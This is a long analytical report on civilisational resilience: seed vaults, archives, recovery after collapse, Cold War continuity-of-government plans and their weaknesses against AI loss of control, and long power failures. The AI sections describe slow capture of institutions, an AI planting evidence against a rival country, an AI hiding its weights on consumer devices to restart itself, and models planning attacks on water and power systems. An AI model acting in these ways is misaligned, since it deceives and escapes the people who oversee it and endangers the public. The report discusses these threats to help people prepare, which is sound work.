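The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its genebank near Aleppo, Syria. Westengen, Lusty and colleagues report in *Safeguarding a global seed heritage from Syria to Svalbard* that it had secured duplicates of more than 80% of its collection before war drove out the last staff in 2014. ICARDA took back 38,073 samples from the Svalbard seed vault in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and about 24,000 in 2019. It grew new seed from them at its new sites, resumed supplying breeders and began sending fresh copies to the vault, including 2,707 in June 2025. According to NordGen's records, other genebanks have withdrawn only ten samples to regrow, three of barley and seven of rye.

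The Svalbard Global Seed Vault backs up seed collections that plant breeders use. A breeder who needs resistance to a new disease may screen thousands of old varieties, cross the few resistant ones with a high-yielding crop and select among the offspring for years. War, fire or mismanagement can destroy a collection in a day. The vault's operators acknowledge that it could help in a global catastrophe, but they consider its backup of individual collections far more valuable.

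The Svalbard Global Seed Vault can restore only the seeds that genebanks have sent it. Ukraine's October 2026 deposit was its first since Russia's full-scale invasion, and only about a tenth of the national collection of more than 154,300 samples has reached Svalbard, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*. As part of the same project, workers moved 51,000 samples to western Ukraine. Many genebanks in poorer countries depend on outside money to grow, pack and ship their seed.

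The Svalbard vault's building has also needed repairs. In October 2016, after unusual warmth and heavy rain, water ran about 15 metres into the 100-metre entrance tunnel and froze there, according to Popular Science's *Turns out the Svalbard seed vault is probably fine*. The water never threatened the seeds, but the tunnel had also leaked during earlier spring thaws. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel* describes the remedy, a waterproof concrete tunnel and a separate building for equipment that gives off heat. By 2019 Norway had spent about €20 million on the upgrade, more than twice the €8.3 million the vault cost to build.

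Åsmund Asdal, the vault's coordinator, says in Sierra Club's *Is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault Truly Impregnable?* that its planners never intended to make it "climate change-proof". NordGen now says it doesn't expect climate change to affect the vault. That is plausible as long as Norway can keep repairing it, but survivors of a collapse could not count on repairs.

### Why survivors could make little use of the seeds

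Survivors would need a ship or aircraft to reach Svalbard and a way through locked doors, since no staff live at the vault. They would then have to find the right box among about 4,000. NordGen has put a film label listing the contents on every box deposited up to 2023, so survivors might manage without the online database.

Each sample is also tiny. Five hundred wheat seeds weigh about 20 grams, enough to sow a couple of square metres. If every seed sown yields *r* seeds and people replant the whole crop each time, the harvest in season *n* is

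0.02 × *r*^*n* kilograms

A hundred people living on wheat would eat about 22 tonnes a year. If each harvest returned twenty times the seed sown, one sample could feed them from the fifth harvest. At a fourfold return, which was common on medieval farms, it would take eleven harvests. A tonne of ordinary wheat left in a barn contains 50,000 times as much seed as the sample and is ready to sow. The old varieties would be more useful for maize, because most modern maize is hybrid and its saved seed does not breed true.

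Many of the vault's varieties suit a particular climate and soil, and few survivors would know which ones to choose or how to grow them without machinery and fertiliser. A regional store with sacks of cold-tolerant seed and planting instructions would help them far more. The vault might be useful again generations later to a society with ships and plant breeders, if some of the seed was still alive.

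### Archives for knowledge

Knowledge is easier to store than seeds, because a page needs no cooling and can exist in thousands of copies. Several groups have still built special archives. The Norwegian company Piql opened one of these, the Arctic World Archive, in a disused coal mine on Svalbard in 2017. It stores data on photographic film, which its makers expect to last for centuries. In 2020 GitHub, a company that hosts software code, deposited there a copy of every active public project on its site, about 21 terabytes on 186 reels. Most of it is in machine-readable patterns of dots, and a guide in ordinary text explains how to decode them.

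In Austria, Martin Kunze's Memory of Mankind project stores printed ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt and gives contributors small ceramic tokens that show its location. The Long Now Foundation, an American group that promotes long-term thinking, etched about 13,000 pages on the world's languages into a palm-sized nickel disk. The Arch Mission Foundation sent a library of 30 million pages to the Moon on an Israeli lander that crashed there in 2019. The cheapest approach is a printed handbook, such as Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), which explains how to restart farming, basic chemistry and manufacturing with simple materials.

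| Store | What survivors need to find it | What they need to read it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's code on Svalbard | A ship and a way into the mine | A lens for the guide, a scanner and computer for the code | Nothing until they have working computers |
| Ceramic tablets at Hallstatt | A token, or someone who remembers the mine | Eyesight and a language they know | Mostly learn about the past |
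| Nickel language disk | Luck, as copies are few | A microscope | Translate other records |
| Library on the Moon | Space travel | A microscope, then a computer | Nothing during recovery |
| Printed handbook | A search of houses and libraries | Eyesight and literacy | Follow the simpler instructions at once |

The durable archives do worst on the first test because each exists in one or a few places. Suppose one store has a 10% chance of reaching a group that can use it, while each copy of a printed handbook has a 1% chance. With a thousand copies, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%. The copies' chances would not be fully independent, since a flood or a change of language could make many of them useless together, but a thousand books would still be more likely than the single store to reach such a group in the first few decades.

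Most towns also have a library, so technical books would probably survive any disaster that left the buildings standing. Applying them is harder. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989 and needed it again about a decade later. Few records remained, most of the experienced staff had gone, and engineers took years to make the material work. They eventually learned that the original process had depended on an impurity in the ingredients that nobody had known was important. If a modern factory can lose a process this way, a village working from a textbook would lose many more.

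### Hanson's argument about scale

Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes at length, objects to storing books and machines because it takes so many people to use them. A tractor needs diesel and spare parts, and the refineries and factories that make them depend on thousands of specialists. Hanson compares a refuge full of modern capital to the unsuitable medicines, books and computers that rich countries give to poor ones. He expects that a hundred survivors would start by hunting and gathering, take up simple farming as their numbers grew, and return to industry only once they had a large, dense farming population.

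Simple arithmetic supports him. If nine workers in ten must produce food, a group of 100 people with 50 working adults can spare five for other work. One might be a potter and another a midwife, but nobody could spend years learning to make glass lenses. At the same proportions, a district of 10,000 people could spare about 500 specialists, enough for a smithy, a school and a small printing shop.

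The argument is much weaker if more people survive, as Beckstead expects after a collapse. He says the residents of a refuge might train others, but hunter-gatherers may starve like everyone else if the collapse comes with a global food crisis. With 800,000 survivors, some districts could soon use books that would be useless to Hanson's hundred survivors.

Some knowledge is useful to a group of any size. Thirty people can boil their water, dig latrines away from the well and have the midwife wash her hands, and these habits might save more lives than any machine in the refuge. A sensible refuge would add a short handbook on these practices to Hanson's farmers and hand tools.

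### Would survivors rebuild?

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020) considers disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. In the two worse cases, the survivors also face wrecked infrastructure and a disrupted climate. She judges extinction within about a generation unlikely even in the worst case.

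One reason to agree with her is that many separate groups would all have to fail. If 8,000 groups of 100 people each had only a 1% chance of lasting, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be far below one in a billion. But groups in the same cold, hungry world would tend to fail for the same reasons, so that figure is much too low.

The cause of the collapse also determines what survivors have left. After a pandemic that quickly killed 99% of people, the survivors would have a hundred times as much stored food per person as people have now, and spoilage would limit them more than quantity. In a nuclear winter, people would eat the stores before the population fell so low.

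Past disasters are only partly comparable to a worldwide collapse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in about five years. The survivors kept their courts, crafts and universities, although the population took about two centuries to recover. In Greece, the palace societies fell around 1200 BC and writing disappeared for about 400 years, until the Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no literate neighbours to learn from.

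Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many past collapses left ordinary people better off, because they could farm for themselves and escape their rulers' taxes. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, partly because so few people could now feed themselves. This seems right to me for rich countries, but less so for places where most families still farm.

Materials would be plentiful. The world has about four tonnes of steel in use per person, so if 99.99% of people died, there would be roughly 40,000 tonnes for each survivor. Smiths could reforge much of it with charcoal, without mining or smelting ore.

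Fuel is the greater difficulty, because industrial societies have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Brazil makes some of its steel with charcoal from tree plantations, and water wheels and turbines can supply power. But in *Out of the ashes* (2015), an essay for *Aeon*, Dartnell concludes that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. Some large coal seams still lie near the surface. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) argues for leaving such coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it.

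Small populations can also lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost bone tools and fitted clothing after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because a few thousand people produce too few outstanding craftsmen for others to copy. Other researchers dispute this and think the Tasmanians may have stopped needing those things. If Henrich is right, 800,000 people in contact with one another would keep far more skills than the same number in isolated bands, so boats, roads and radios could matter as much as books for preserving skills.

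### What recovery means for the resilience layer

In the three-layer model, e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. It can be split according to when people die out:

e = d + (1 − d) × k × u

where

- d is the chance that everyone dies within about a generation;
- k is the chance that industrial society collapses, if people survive that long;
- u is the chance that the survivors' descendants never recover and eventually die out.

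Suppose, purely as an illustration, that d = 0.1%, k = 20% and u = 5%. Then e is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the failure to recover. Halving u would cut e to about 0.6%, while eliminating d would cut it only to 1.0%. If recovery were almost certain, with u at 0.1%, e would be about 0.12% and a collapse would add little to the risk of extinction.

The value of u depends partly on how long people stay few and poor. If 800,000 survivors had to grow to 6 million, roughly England's population when its industrial revolution began, it would take them about 200 years at 1% growth a year. At 0.1%, which is closer to the long-run pace of early farming societies, it would take about 2,000 years. Hanson allowed 20,000 years for a hundred people to regain today's numbers and productivity. The table gives the chance that a fatal disaster strikes during each period, at two constant annual rates.

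| Length of recovery | One in 10,000 a year | One in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 years | 18% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 years | 86% | 2.3% |

The lower rate is the upper limit on natural extinction risk that researchers infer from the survival of the genus *Homo*. If it applied to the survivors, even a very slow recovery would be fairly safe. The higher rate is a guess for people with few hunting skills who live among abandoned reactors, warheads and laboratory pathogens. It is probably too high for the later millennia, when most of those dangers would have decayed. Archives and seed stores reduce u mainly by shortening the recovery, so they are worth much more if the true rate is closer to the higher one.

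A fast recovery could also go badly. *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (Belfield, 2023) discusses the link between collapse and existential risk, and much of that link depends on what kind of society follows. Whoever controlled the surviving grain, fuel and weapons could dominate everyone nearby, and a new industrial power might rebuild nuclear weapons before anyone had rebuilt treaties or warning systems. The records that speed up recovery could also speed up rearmament. Archivists can reduce the danger by leaving out instructions for making weapons and pathogens, which nobody needs in order to grow food, forge steel or treat an infection.

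## Cold War plans for continuity of government and their use against AI

Rationing, quarantine and distributing seed all need someone whose orders people accept. After a collapse, that could be whoever holds the grain and the weapons. Continuity of government plans are meant to keep lawful authority and its core functions working after an attack or disaster. The United States spent billions of dollars on such plans during the Cold War. *Raven Rock* (2017), by the journalist Garrett Graff, is a history of them. Many details are still secret, so outsiders know more about the buildings than about how leaders would have governed from them.

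### Succession, bunkers and draft orders

One bomb on Washington could have killed everyone with the authority to respond to it. The Constitution makes the vice president the successor to a president who dies, and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 puts the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet next in line. Since they might all die together, one cabinet member stays away when the president addresses Congress each year. In 1958 President Eisenhower also appointed a group of private citizens by letter, including the president of the broadcaster CBS, to run emergency agencies after an attack.

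The armed forces' main refuge was Raven Rock, a substitute Pentagon that opened in 1953 inside a Pennsylvania mountain. Civilian leaders would have gone to Mount Weather in Virginia, roughly 80 kilometres from the White House. Congress had a bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. Deseret News' *U.S. Maintains Secret Bunker for Top Officials* reports that the Supreme Court justices also had a shelter.

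The Greenbrier is the best documented of these sites. Construction began in 1959 and took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The bunker had a chamber for each house of Congress and a larger hall for joint sessions. A front company that nominally provided the hotel's television service hid the bunker's purpose. One of the bunker's two vehicle doors was half a metre thick and weighed more than 20 tons, according to Brookings. But the bunker could not survive a direct nuclear hit, as Stars and Stripes (1992) reported, so it was safe only while the Soviet Union didn't know where it was.

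The Greenbrier bunker became public knowledge in 1992, not 1993 as Beckstead states. Ted Gup's article about it appeared in the Washington Post's Sunday magazine on 31 May 1992. Officials had confirmed the story two days earlier, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reported. TIME's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort* reports that several congressional leaders condemned Gup's article for making the bunker useless, while the House majority leader, Richard Gephardt, called the bunker a Cold War relic that probably ought to be mothballed. The government closed it in 1995.

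Officials also drafted orders and proclamations, called presidential emergency action documents, that a president could sign within minutes. The texts are secret, but government memos describe drafts from the 1950s and 1960s that would have suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court), censored the press and let the FBI arrest people on a list of suspected subversives.

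The Air Force kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air at all times from February 1961 to July 1990. It always carried a general who could send launch orders if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

Beckstead lists nine countries with bunkers for their governments. Britain's main bunker was a former stone quarry at Corsham in Wiltshire, with room for about 4,000 people. The government also planned to divide the country into regions, each under a commissioner with sweeping powers, because it doubted that one centre could govern the survivors. By the late 1960s officials had lost faith in Corsham because Soviet missiles could destroy it, and they planned instead to scatter small groups of ministers and staff across several sites. Each new British prime minister also writes by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them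 what to do if the government no longer exists.

The Soviet Union built deep shelters in and around Moscow for party and military leaders. It worried less about lawful succession, since the party could choose a new leader without an election or a court. Its Perimeter system could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, which preserved the power to retaliate but would have done nothing to help survivors get food or water.

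### Exercises and 11 September 2001

The plans were never used in the war they were written for, so the evidence comes from exercises and one real attack. Their most obvious weakness was warning time. The Greenbrier was about five hours' drive from Washington, which might have been acceptable in 1958, when the main danger was bombers that would take hours to arrive. But a missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour, and one from a submarine much less. By the time the bunker was finished, members of Congress could have reached it only if they had left during a crisis, before any attack.

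Leaving early is also risky, because an enemy might read the evacuation as preparation for a first strike. Even a short trip could go wrong. Early in 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ordered a surprise evacuation drill at the White House. By his own account it took about twice as long as it should have, and on the way back guards who had not heard about the drill almost shot the helicopter down.

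Some officials would not have evacuated. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly handed back his evacuation pass when he learned there was no place for his wife. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker, told Gup that he lost interest in the Greenbrier for the same reason. Planners had selected people by the jobs they held and had given little thought to whether those people would abandon their families.

The largest exercises also exposed legal problems. In 1955 about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for relocation sites, and Eisenhower surprised his officials by declaring martial law for the drill. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly rehearsed sending three teams to separate places, each with a cabinet member ready to become president. James Mann reported in *The Armageddon Plan* (2004) that Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld took leading roles, though Cheney was then a congressman and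 Rumsfeld a company executive. A participant told Mann that the planners decided not to reconvene Congress after an attack because governing would be easier without it. A president chosen that way would have had a weak claim to obedience from governors or generals who disagreed.

On 11 September 2001, Vice President Cheney's guards did not move him to the shelter under the White House until more than half an hour after the second plane had hit New York, according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary, went outside to help the wounded at the Pentagon and did not join the military's command centre until almost an hour after the building was hit. President Bush was on Air Force One, where his calls to Washington kept cutting out.

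The order to shoot down hijacked planes caused the most serious confusion. Cheney gave the order from the shelter, although the vice president is not in the military chain of command. He and Bush said the president had approved it in an earlier call, but the commission found no documentary evidence of that call. The order never reached the fighter pilots under the air defence command, though Cheney believed it had. These failures happened while nearly every telephone in the country still worked and nobody was interfering with the government's messages.

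The evacuation of Congress on September 11 also went badly. Helicopters took some of its leaders to Mount Weather, but most members left the Capitol with no instructions about where to meet. Robert Byrd, third in the line of succession, went home. Afterwards Bush kept about a hundred senior officials in bunkers in rotation, and when the press reported this in March 2002, several congressional leaders said nobody had told them.

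### Four assumptions that AI could break

Cold War planners could assume that a nuclear attack would be obvious, that they would know who was responsible, that their own machines would not act against them, and that the emergency would end. Each assumption is doubtful in some AI catastrophes.

Loss of control to AI might not look like an attack. IST's *Q&A*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, predicts that it will come gradually and then suddenly, without blinking red lights or a dramatic blackout. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher quoted in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), thinks there may be no clear moment when people lose the ability to shape their future, and that the loss could feel like a convenience. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes one version, "slow capture", in which institutions come to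 depend on AI systems over some years while their staff forget how to do the work and stop checking it.

The line of succession can't help with slow capture, because it exists to replace leaders who are dead or incapacitated. In slow capture the president is alive and in office, and may be signing whatever the AI systems recommend, so no single event would prompt anyone to open the sealed orders.

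Leaders might also be unsure who the enemy is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government didn't know who did it. Participants who suspected China wanted to move forces to deter an attack on Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI system wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, and it would have been hard to do both.

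A week later in the scenario, the organisers told the participants that autonomous AI agents were responsible. Real officials might never receive such a clear answer, and an AI system could plant evidence pointing to a rival country to gain time. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. It is also limited because each run lasted two hours and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials.

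The old plans depend most on the assumption that the machines they rely on have not been compromised. Cold War engineers prepared for broken wires and for radios burnt out by the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and extra links help against such damage. If each of ten links has an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9%. But the extra links add nothing if all ten run the same compromised software. A listener can tell that something is wrong when a line is dead, but an intruder could send an order over a working line in a perfect copy of the defence secretary's voice. Some participants in the exercises pointed out that an AI agent as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

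Bunkers would also be harder to keep secret from an AI. KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) recounts that the Greenbrier's historian, Bob Conte, noticed odd things before newspapers exposed the bunker there. The building had far too many bathrooms, mostly for men, and politicians such as Gerald Ford and Hubert Humphrey were frequent guests. An AI system with access to building contracts, electricity bills and phone records could look for similar clues at many sites at once.

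The emergency might also have no natural end. After a nuclear war, leaders could leave a bunker once the fallout had decayed. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has hidden pieces of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) across a network of consumer devices, along with a program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are reconnecting the networks, the program restarts the system. The surest defence would be to replace the equipment or never reconnect it, but he thinks leaders would be unlikely to do either unless the damage was close to existential. They would therefore have to decide when to relax controls without knowing for certain that the danger had passed.

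### What would still be useful

The usefulness of Cold War continuity plans depends on which catastrophe AI causes. If a false warning from an AI system starts a nuclear war, the plans apply almost unchanged, because they were written for nuclear war. They are less suited to an AI system that has compromised government networks, and hardly suited at all to gradual capture of the government.

| Measure | After a nuclear war that AI helped to start | When an AI system has compromised networks | During slow capture |
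|---|---|---|---|
| Line of succession | Essential if leaders die | Useful if nobody can reach the president | No use |
| Orders on paper | Useful | Useful, since no intruder can alter them remotely | Little use, as there is no clear moment to act |
| Offline communication | Useful where cables and networks have failed | Essential | Lets officials check claims independently |
| Rehearsed authority | Useful | Essential, since there may be no time to ask | Useful only if staff still practise doing the work themselves |
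| Secret bunkers | Useful for weeks of fallout | Weak, because they are hard to hide | No use |

Offline communication can be as simple as couriers, signed paper and code words that people agreed on face to face. These methods are slow compared with an AI acting at machine speed, so officials outside the capital need to know beforehand what they may do without asking. The British submarine letters are an extreme example. Gruetzemacher suggests similar protocols for shutdowns, which operators would follow if they could not reach anyone in charge.

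Such a protocol is also dangerous, because a fault in the telephone network, or a saboteur who cut it, could cause operators to shut down systems that people need to stay alive. A sensible rule would require several independent signs of trouble before anyone acted alone, and would begin with steps that are easy to reverse. People also have to practise, since officials on 11 September 2001 had plans and still lost contact with one another. An exercise in which every screen might show false information would be much harder than the ones the Cold War planners ran.

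### Planning for loss of control in 2025 and 2026

Several think tanks and governments have begun to plan for a loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND report, found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the warning signs would be, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on the developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently during testing. The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control, tracking of computing resources, protection for whistleblowers and regular training exercises at AI companies. It also recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

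Others have tried to fill in the missing definitions. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, deception and manipulation of users, with a five-level scale to help organisations decide when to act. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control already appears in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice, although lawmakers have no shared understanding of the term. An indicator scale would be most useful for slow capture, where nothing else would set off an alarm. It would be less useful if the AI system had learned which signs people were watching for.

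Gruetzemacher's framework is the nearest equivalent to a Cold War war plan. For accidents, such as AI agents driving one another into a runaway loop, he wants automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading. For a hostile system he wants a ladder of measures that need approval at progressively higher levels:

- Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre.
- Class 1 measures restrict networks, computing or robots more widely.
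- Class 2 measures shut down power and industry over large areas, which could itself kill huge numbers of people.

He suggests that leaders should move up a class only when the damage from the incident reaches about the level that the next class would cause. But leaders would have to decide before they knew how bad the damage would be. On expected deaths alone, a shutdown is worthwhile if

q × r × L > C

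where

- q is the probability that the threat is real;
- r is the chance that a shutdown would stop it;
- L is the number of people who would otherwise die;
- C is the number of people whom the shutdown would kill.

If C is 100 million, r is 0.5 and L is everyone alive, about 8 billion, the shutdown is worthwhile once q exceeds 2.5%. Almost nobody would accept that as grounds for killing 100 million people, and under this rule anyone who could forge a moderately convincing alarm could cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, though he concedes that it may not be available quickly. Lowering C through stored food and backup systems makes the choice less terrible, and he expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they know people would survive it. But he doubts that government preparations would work on this scale,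 citing Graff's history of the Cold War plans.

Participants in the RAND exercises independently reached similar conclusions. They wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, backups for finance, food and health care, and a prearranged line to China. It is unclear whether the recently announced US–China channel for AI incidents would work if both sides distrusted their own networks.

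Governments have made uneven progress in preparing for AI emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services that September. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. A member of parliament later asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied in March 2026 that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the United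 States, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended contingency planning for AI risks and a working group led partly by the National Security Council.

### Emergency powers and seizures of power

Plans that let a few people govern without Congress or the courts could also help those people stay in power. A leader might exaggerate or invent an AI incident, and the public would find the claim hard to check because only a few specialists could inspect the computer systems holding the evidence. Shutdown powers are especially tempting because a leader could also use them to silence opponents. Participants in two of the RAND exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

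States of emergency also tend to last. The national emergency that Bush declared in September 2001 was still in force more than twenty years later, because presidents kept renewing it. If an AI system might still be hiding somewhere, a government would have a reason, perhaps a sincere one, to keep renewing its emergency powers indefinitely.

Advanced AI could also remove an older protection against dictatorship. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and that AI systems could replace these people. A president with emergency powers and obedient AI systems might need hardly anyone's consent. The paper recommends that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. These measures would protect against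 a human usurper, but they depend on the technical control over AI that the emergency has put in doubt.

Other safeguards are legal, and several are decades overdue. Members of both US parties have proposed that national emergencies should expire after 30 days unless Congress approves them. In 2020 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill that would make presidents disclose the draft emergency documents to Congress. Congress also needs a way to keep working after a disaster. Governors in most states can appoint replacement senators, but House seats stay empty until an election. In 2003 an expert commission recommended a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments. Congress instead required special elections within 49 days of a disaster that leaves more than 100 vacancies. That is a long time for a president to rule without a working legislature, and voting might not be possible by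 then.

For AI incidents, Gruetzemacher suggests requiring two people to authenticate themselves physically before a power station restarts after a shutdown. Governments could apply the same rule to shutdowns, with the second person outside the president's chain of command. Gruetzemacher also says a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power should count as a failure.

Much of this conflicts with the secrecy of the Cold War plans. Congressional leaders argued in 1992 that the Greenbrier was worthless once its location was public. But if anyone can forge an order, soldiers and engineers need to know beforehand who may give one, what it should look like and when it expires. Governments could publish these rules while keeping the code words secret.

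## Living through the loss of electricity and networks

An order to shut down a country's power grid would endanger people much as an attack on it would. Most deaths would come after the first day or two, once batteries, generator fuel and the water in water towers ran out.

### How a long failure would kill

Most cities pump water into towers or reservoirs that hold roughly a day's supply, so the taps run dry about a day after the pumps stop. Sewage also backs up. A person needs about 15 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing, so a city of a million people would need 15,000 tonnes a day, or 500 loads in 30-tonne tankers. Many people would drink from rivers polluted with untreated sewage.

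Hospital generators commonly have fuel for a few days. People on dialysis usually need treatment three times a week, and most die within a couple of weeks without it. Insulin keeps for about a month at room temperature, so the loss of factories and deliveries would endanger people with diabetes more than the loss of refrigeration.

Deliveries would soon stop because filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, and shops and warehouses need networks to order goods and take payment. When the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its network for about a day in July 2022, debit payments failed across the country and some people couldn't reach emergency services, even though the power stayed on. City shops hold only a few days' food, and chilled food would spoil first.

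These failures also make one another worse. During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, grid operators cut power to some natural gas facilities, which then could not supply the power stations. More than 4 million homes lost electricity, and the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold.

Puerto Rico had the longest large blackout in recent American history. Hurricane Maria cut power to nearly all of its 3.3 million people in September 2017, and reconnecting the last of them took about eleven months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. A Harvard-led survey found that by the end of 2017 the average household had spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. Relatives linked about a third of the deaths reported in the survey to delayed or interrupted medical care.

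If a worldwide failure killed people at the same rate as in Puerto Rico, about 7 million would die in half a year. The storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, but this estimate is still almost certainly far too low. The mainland United States sent Puerto Rico food, fuel, generators and repair crews, and no one could send such help in a worldwide failure.

### What could cause it

| Cause | What it damages | Warning | What slows recovery |
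|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Control software, sometimes machinery | Usually none | Working out which computers are safe to use |
| Nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere | Electronics across an area as large as the United States | Minutes at most | Replacing electronics and transformers |
| Solar storm | Transformers and satellites | Hours to days | Replacing transformers, if many burn out |
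| Extreme pandemic | Nothing at first, but maintenance stops | Weeks | Workers who are ill or afraid to come in |

A high-altitude nuclear explosion releases an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that overloads electronics without directly harming people. Large transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Experts disagree about how many a solar storm would ruin. In 2012 the body that sets North American grid standards thought a storm was more likely to shut down the grid than to destroy transformers on a large scale. A solar storm shut down Quebec's grid in 1989, and 6 million people lost power for about nine hours.

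AI is most directly relevant to cyberattacks. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first leading model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

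The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against water and power systems. The best three produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, did so in 36.2%, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Frenos gave the models the information they needed, and some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. These rates therefore measure planning, which is only part of an attack.

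Attackers have already used AI against utilities. In January 2026, intruders at a Mexican water company used Claude to find a login screen connected to the control system, but failed to get through it. According to Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?*, US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of Siemens industrial controller.

Cyberattacks have rarely caused physical damage so far. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer concludes from official records that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid. When hackers took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water station in 2023, probably using the factory password, staff disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Pro-Russian hackers failed to disable a Swedish power plant in 2025, according to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. In late November 2026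 an Indian newspaper reported that a cyberattack had blacked out several Israeli cities, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) calls the report unconfirmed.

Ukraine is the clearest case of successful manual recovery. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers there, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. However, only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026).

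The head of the security company Dragos says that until about 2021 control systems differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each destructive attack separately, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, a Japanese-language report. AI could do much of that design work. Even so, GovAI, a research organisation, chose a week-long regional blackout affecting 100 million people as its severe case for the United States, and considered smaller attacks more likely. The 2026 evidence supports preparing for outages of that size. It has much less bearing on a worldwide failure lasting months, which would require attackers to break many different grids and keep them broken.

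### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Jessica Moersdorf and others, estimates what a worldwide loss of industry would do to maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. The researchers divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 kilometres across and fitted an equation of the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where the *x* values are nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, and each β is an effect estimated from present-day farms. Because of the logarithm, losing an input cuts the yield by a percentage. They then replaced today's inputs with what farmers would have after a collapse.

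In the first year, farmers still have diesel, but only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser and 10% of the pesticides. Pumps that need electricity or diesel stop. From the second year, there are no tractors, factory-made fertilisers or pesticides, and the only manure comes from the cattle that pull the ploughs.

| Region | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
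| North America and Oceania | about 30% | about 48% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | about 44% |
| Asia | about 32% on average over both periods | |
| Africa | about 26% on average over both periods | |

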